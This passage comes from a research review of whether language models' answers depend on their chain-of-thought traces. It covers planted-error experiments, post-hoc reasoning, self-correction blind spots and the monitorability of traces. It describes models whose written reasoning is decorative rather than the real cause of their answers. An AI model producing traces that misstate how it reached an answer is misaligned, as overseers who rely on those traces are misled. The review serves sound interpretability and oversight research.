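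Researchers can also train a model to answer from the trace alone, as *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* does. According to a summary from the Hoover Institution, the resulting traces are more sensitive to changes and work better when other models read them, and the method recovers much of the performance of stronger alternatives.

These restrictions make the answer depend on the trace. The reasoning can still be post-hoc if the model sees the question while it writes the trace, because the final step would have to use an argument that had no part in choosing the answer. CausalCoT makes this harder by splitting up the argument, but some part of the system still has to read the whole question to decide what the sub-questions are. The results also don't show how much an ordinary model that can see the question depends on its trace.

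### From small models and puzzles to large reasoning models

The models in the before-and-after comparison had at most 7 billion parameters, and their training was narrow. Training on thousands of examples of one puzzle gives a model many chances to find a shortcut. Developers of large reasoning models usually train on a wide range of problems and allow much longer traces. Many of those problems are too hard to answer without a trace, so useful traces should earn more reward. Accuracy and CIR rose together on the hardest MATH problems, which supports this.

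OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models become better at reasoning without a trace as their base models predict text more accurately, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Greater size and better pretraining can therefore reduce dependence on the trace, even if reinforcement learning on hard problems increases it. Even after reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1's answers to easy multiple-choice questions were readable from its activations almost immediately.

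The tasks on which CIR ended near zero would thus probably differ in a large reasoning model. Such a model might write careful, useful traces for the Futoshiki puzzles, where Llama's trace shrank to a placeholder. It might also solve in a single pass some of the geometry problems for which the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model needed to write out its working.

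## How dependence changes with task difficulty

If a model depends on its trace only when it cannot answer without one, the trace should matter more on tasks that are harder for that model. Renee Jia and Di Mu tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* by planting errors in traces on tasks of varying difficulty, which they measured by the model's accuracy on each task. They concluded that traces change from decorative to load-bearing as accuracy falls. Planted errors did lead to more wrong answers on harder tasks, but dependence on the trace is only one possible reason.

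### One altered step, three outcomes

Jia and Mu mainly tested Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters that is not a reasoning model. They took questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks on which earlier models had done badly. Of the 11,390 questions, they kept the 7,691 that Gemma answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through each trace, deleted everything after it, and had Gemma continue.

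In one example, a step adds 3 apples to 5 and gets 8. The altered step has the shopper buy 7 more apples, for a total of 12. The model can then respond in three ways:

- *Silent bypass:* it writes that she has 8 apples and never mentions the 7.
- *Self-correction:* it writes that the problem gives 3, not 7, and gets 8.
- *Error propagation:* it continues from 12 and gives a wrong answer.

The distinction between the first two outcomes is unreliable. A language model sorted the unclear cases, and the share of correct continuations it labelled as bypass ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of its instructions. Error propagation does not depend on those instructions, because it requires a wrong final answer.

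"Bypass" is also a misleading name for some of these cases. In one, the altered step gave the value of "not(True)" as true, but Gemma then wrote out the rest of the calculation with the correct value, so what it wrote may have produced the answer.

### Error propagation by task and subject

In each cell of the table, the first number is the model's accuracy on the original questions and the second is the rate of error propagation.

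| Collection | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% / 3.9% | 55.3% / 12.4% | 38.5% / 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% / 22.3% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 52.4% / 2.7% |
| BBH | 57.9% / 40.9% | 40.1% / 65.5% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama propagate more errors as their accuracy falls. Llama is less accurate than Gemma on all three collections and propagates more errors on each, which suggests that propagation depends on how difficult a question is for the particular model, not just on the question itself.

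Comparing subjects within MMLU is cleaner, because every question has four options and the edits are of the same five kinds. Gemma's propagation rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, to 53.7% in global facts. The highest figure comes from only 54 continuations, but the rate was nearly as high in college mathematics, at 52.2%, where accuracy was 36%. Jia and Mu consider this their cleanest evidence.

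Keeping only questions that the model first answered correctly complicates the comparison between subjects, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. If Gemma either knew an answer or guessed at random among the four options, its 36% accuracy in college mathematics would mean that about 59% of its correct answers were guesses, compared with 2.5% in high-school psychology. When a trace reached the correct answer by luck, any change to it can easily lead to a different answer, even if the model doesn't follow the planted error.

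There is some evidence that Gemma followed the errors. Words found only in the altered step reappeared more often in continuations that ended in wrong answers than in those labelled as bypass, though on BBH the rates were only 1.7% and 0.8%. A harmless edit, like the correct step that von Recum and colleagues inserted as a baseline, would show how many answers change even when the edit introduces no error.

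### Right answers that the software marked wrong

Two people independently labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations. Of 35 BBH continuations that the software had classed as error propagation, they found that 14 had reached the right answer. The software had usually mistaken a stray letter "A" in the text for the model's answer. It made no such mistakes in the GSM8K and MMLU samples that the annotators checked for this problem.

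In a random sample of 25 BBH continuations, human labels lowered the measured rate of error propagation from 44% to 24% (six wrong answers out of 25). The human-labeled rate for MMLU was 15% (four out of 27). With samples this small, the difference between BBH and MMLU could easily be due to chance.

If the software misjudged 40% of the BBH cases overall, the published rate of 40.9% would fall to about 25%, close to MMLU's 22.3%. Most of the apparent rise from MMLU to BBH could therefore be a scoring error. Very high rates on tasks with one-word answers, such as 87.1% on formal fallacies and 85.1% on sports understanding, are especially suspect. The contrast between MMLU subjects does not depend on the BBH scores.

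### Difficulty and the type of error

The raw comparison between collections also confounds difficulty with the type of error, because Jia and Mu changed numbers and operators in GSM8K traces but used text edits on MMLU and BBH, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer or adding a misleading analogy. They therefore tested the missing combinations of difficulty and error type, using multistep arithmetic from BBH as the hard task.

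| Type of edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The software can score these answers reliably because they are whole numbers. Propagation was higher on the hard task for both types of edit, and 16 times as high for numerical edits. That ratio is probably too large, because the GSM8K figure combines number changes, which propagated in 8.6% of cases, with operator swaps, which propagated in 2.6%. The hard task's figure of 64.5% appears to come only from number changes, and comparing it with the 8.6% gives a ratio of about 7.5.

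Numerical edits had a larger effect when the task was arithmetic. On the hard arithmetic task, switching from text to numerical edits raised propagation by 46 points. On two other BBH tasks, the same switch lowered it, by 4 points on Boolean expressions and 8 on counting objects.

These large differences seem to conflict with the paper's main result, that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the "explained deviance" and the type of edit for 0.8%. Deviance measures how badly a statistical model's predictions fit the outcomes, and explained deviance is how much adding the factors reduces it, here by about 3,610. A rough calculation from the published rates puts the initial deviance at about 32,000, so difficulty, type and their interaction together explain about 11% of it. Difficulty accounts for 98.8% of that 11%, not of all variation in whether errors propagate. A low total is common when each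 outcome is yes or no, so it doesn't mean that difficulty is unimportant.

The split between difficulty and type is also hard to interpret, because the regression represents difficulty by ranking four groups of tasks (GSM8K, MMLU, most of BBH, and multistep arithmetic) that also differ in subject and format. The multistep arithmetic group contains only numerical edits, so the regression can attribute some of the damage caused by the type of edit to difficulty. The table of four rates is therefore more informative than the 98.8% figure.

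Jia and Mu report a similar contrast in Llama, where numerical edits propagated about 12% of the time on GSM8K and 78% on multistep arithmetic. They could not replicate the text edits on GSM8K. After a confident statement of a wrong answer, 97.7% of Llama's continuations were empty.

### The distilled reasoning model

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B propagated relatively few errors on all three collections, even on BBH, where its accuracy was only 20.2%. Jia and Mu attribute the low propagation to reinforcement learning, which they think taught the model to check its work. But the distilled model was trained to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1, so it may have learned to do this without undergoing reinforcement learning itself.

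The location of the edits suggests a different explanation for the low propagation. The model writes a long thinking section and then a response with numbered steps, and Jia and Mu edited only the steps in the response. If the thinking section was still in the model's input, the model could have taken the correct answer from there. Low propagation would then be a sign that the model relied on the unedited part of its trace. The paper's appendix does not specify whether the thinking section stayed in the input.

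*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more suitable test, which changes the conclusion of the thinking section and checks whether the final answer follows the change. Repeating the test with the thinking section removed would also help show where the model got its answers.

Errors inside the thinking section can do much more harm. When Yang and colleagues placed unhelpful reasoning there, models distilled from R1 lost up to 92% of their original accuracy. However, they often inserted entire solutions, and von Recum and colleagues found that single wrong steps in the thinking section usually did little damage.

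### Errors that a model does not notice

Models might follow planted errors on hard tasks because they cannot tell that the steps are wrong. On easy tasks, they might use their traces just as much but notice the errors and work around them. If so, the error propagation rate measures how well a model detects errors, and a low rate is weak evidence that the model does not use an unaltered trace.

Kang and colleagues' addition experiment fits this reading, since the model usually ignored a changed number only when it could shift its attention away from that number.

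The two explanations overlap because a model that can work out a step by itself can both recognise an error in that step and do without it. Researchers can separate the explanations by keeping the problem the same and making the error easier to notice.

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) added either 1 or 101 to a number in the models' reasoning traces for four sets of maths word problems. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered more often from the larger error, although the size of the error did not change how hard the problem was to solve without a trace. GPT-4 also recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the question or trace, and least often when the same wrong number appeared twice. How often an error carries through to the final answer can therefore vary even when the need for a trace stays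 the same.

This could help explain the low rates on GSM8K, where many of the numbers in a trace come directly from the question. Jia and Mu found that an error's size had almost no effect on how often it propagated in multistep arithmetic. Adding 1 to a number led to propagation in 68.1% of cases, and doubling it in 66.4%. But a doubled intermediate result may look as plausible as the correct one.

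#### Whether the model could have corrected the error

Early tests of error detection suggested that models miss many errors. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023), the best model, GPT-4, found mistakes with an accuracy of only 52.87%. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) notes that models with high scores on maths problems often fail to find the error in someone else's solution, and Yang and colleagues found that distilled reasoning models were much worse at recognising incorrect solutions than at solving the same questions.

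Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct errors that they could have corrected. He put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response, and measured how often the model then reached the right answer. The *blind spot* is the proportion of successes lost when the error is in the model's response:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the response / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

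On a task of tracking objects as people swap them, Llama 3.3 70B was right 93.1% of the time when an error was in the user's message and 12.7% when the error was in the model's own response. The blind spot, which is the proportional drop in accuracy between the two, is 1 − 0.127/0.931, or about 0.86. Across 14 non-reasoning models, it averaged 0.645 on three sets of simpler questions and maths problems. Adding "Wait" after the error raised average accuracy on altered GSM8K solutions from 18.3% to 79.6%, so the models could solve most of these problems.

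This weakens the idea that models follow errors only because they can't correct them, but it doesn't show that they recognised the errors. When the error is in the user's message, the model can ignore it and write a new solution. A correct answer then shows that the model can solve the problem with a new trace, but not that it could have answered without one.

Many of the planted solutions also ended with a wrong final answer, after which a model may stop. This could partly explain why the models in Tsui's tests failed to recover from 82% of the altered GSM8K solutions, while Gemma gave wrong answers in less than 10% of the GSM8K cases in Jia and Mu's tests. Gemma still had to write the rest of the solution, which gave it a chance to recalculate.

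Tsui also changed how often models corrected errors by altering their activations instead of the text. He shifted the activations at the end of the error towards the pattern the model shows when the error is in a user's message. On GSM8K, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 31.4%, compared with 2.8% for a random shift. The model had therefore failed on some problems it was able to solve.

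Jia and Mu had less success with a similar method. They could often predict from Gemma's activations whether an error would propagate, but pushing the activations along the predictive direction had no clear effect. A stronger method using eight directions changed the outcome in only 14 of 57 cases of error propagation.

Models may find their own errors harder to catch than planted ones. Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models may have lacked the ability to correct the error, or they may still have failed to use what they knew.

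#### Evidence that would separate the explanations

To test this directly, researchers would have the model look for each planted error in a separate conversation, then compare easy and hard tasks using only the errors it could find. If those errors still propagated more often on harder tasks, the model's inability to detect errors could not explain the increase. The model might still fail to look for errors while writing, so the experiment should also measure whether it can answer without a trace.

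Resampling avoids the problem because it does not plant errors. In tests by Du and colleagues, Qwen3's responses typically had at least one step that changed the final answer's probability enough to pass their 10-point threshold, but most responses had no such step when the prompt contained a hint. The hint makes an answer available without reasoning, so this result supports the idea that dependence falls when the model has an easier way to get an answer. It is not conclusive, because the small nudges that Macar and colleagues describe could each fall below the threshold.

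### Hard questions and long calculations

A question can be hard for a model without requiring many consecutive steps. For example, some of MMLU's global facts questions test knowledge of world statistics. Writing more text will not supply a statistic the model doesn't know, but a false statement in the trace could still sway a model that is unsure. Conversely, each step in following an object through thirty swaps is easy, but the task may take more consecutive steps than one forward pass allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a trace to be necessary for this kind of serial work.

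*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compares problems by the number of steps they require, which it estimates for MATH problems from the number of equations. Without a trace, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 45.5% on one-step problems to 15.4% on problems with at least seven steps. With a trace, accuracy stayed between 82% and 88%, so the benefit of the trace rose from about 40 points to about 70.

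The same model showed a similar pattern on HumanEval, a collection of programming problems. As the code became more deeply nested, accuracy without a trace fell from 28.6% to 17.7% and then to 0%, while accuracy with a trace was 95.2%, 83.2% and 86.2%. Counting equations or levels of nesting only roughly estimates how many steps depend on one another, but these results show that the need for a trace can grow while accuracy with one changes relatively little.

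*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) instead keeps the task the same and compares 25 open models. The task has known intermediate results, so the experimenters could alter a step exactly and measure how much the answer depended on it. Larger models depended more on the altered steps, up to a limit. If dependence rose only with how difficult the task was for each model, larger models would have depended less on these steps, since they were generally better at the task.

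The likely explanation is that none of the models with up to 14 billion parameters could do the task without a reasoning trace. When they answered directly, their accuracy was about 4%, no better than chance. The more capable models therefore still needed the written steps, but were better at carrying them out.

Dependence and accuracy on individual steps had a correlation of 0.99. Part of this correlation may come from how dependence is measured, because a model that makes another mistake after the altered step is unlikely to reach the answer that step implies. But among capable models, dependence still rose with size when the experimenters considered only problems the model had solved before the edit. Post-training made little difference to dependence in Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, where the base and post-trained versions differed by no more than 0.03.

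A model's answer will therefore depend most on its trace when the model can carry out the written steps but cannot answer without them. This fits the 2023 results, in which dependence first rose and then fell with model size and was greater for longer sums. It also explains why METR's complex hints required a trace even though the hidden calculations were simple. DeepSeek-R1 commits to an answer later on GPQA than on MMLU, but this is harder to interpret because the GPQA questions may require both more steps and less familiar facts.

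### Larger models

Jia and Mu did not test models with 70 billion or more parameters, so it is unclear whether their gradient continues in larger ones. In other experiments on larger models, error propagation does not simply increase with difficulty. When Tsui placed errors in Claude Sonnet 4's own response, the model reached the right answer on 65.5% of altered GSM8K problems and 57.6% of a harder set of maths problems. On trivial questions, such as 1 + 1, it did so only 42.7% of the time.

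The format of the planted text may explain the poor result on trivial questions. It was a complete wrong answer, such as "The answer is 3", which left the model no calculation to finish. When the error came in a longer solution, the model had more material to check. A comparison of easy and hard tasks in large models should therefore place errors at the same stage of the solution and leave the same amount of work.

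The tasks would also have to be harder than those given to Gemma. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of a set of arithmetic problems without a reasoning trace, so such a model may no longer need one for multistep arithmetic. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* recommends tracking accuracy without a trace because dependence may begin to fall once larger models can solve multistep problems directly.
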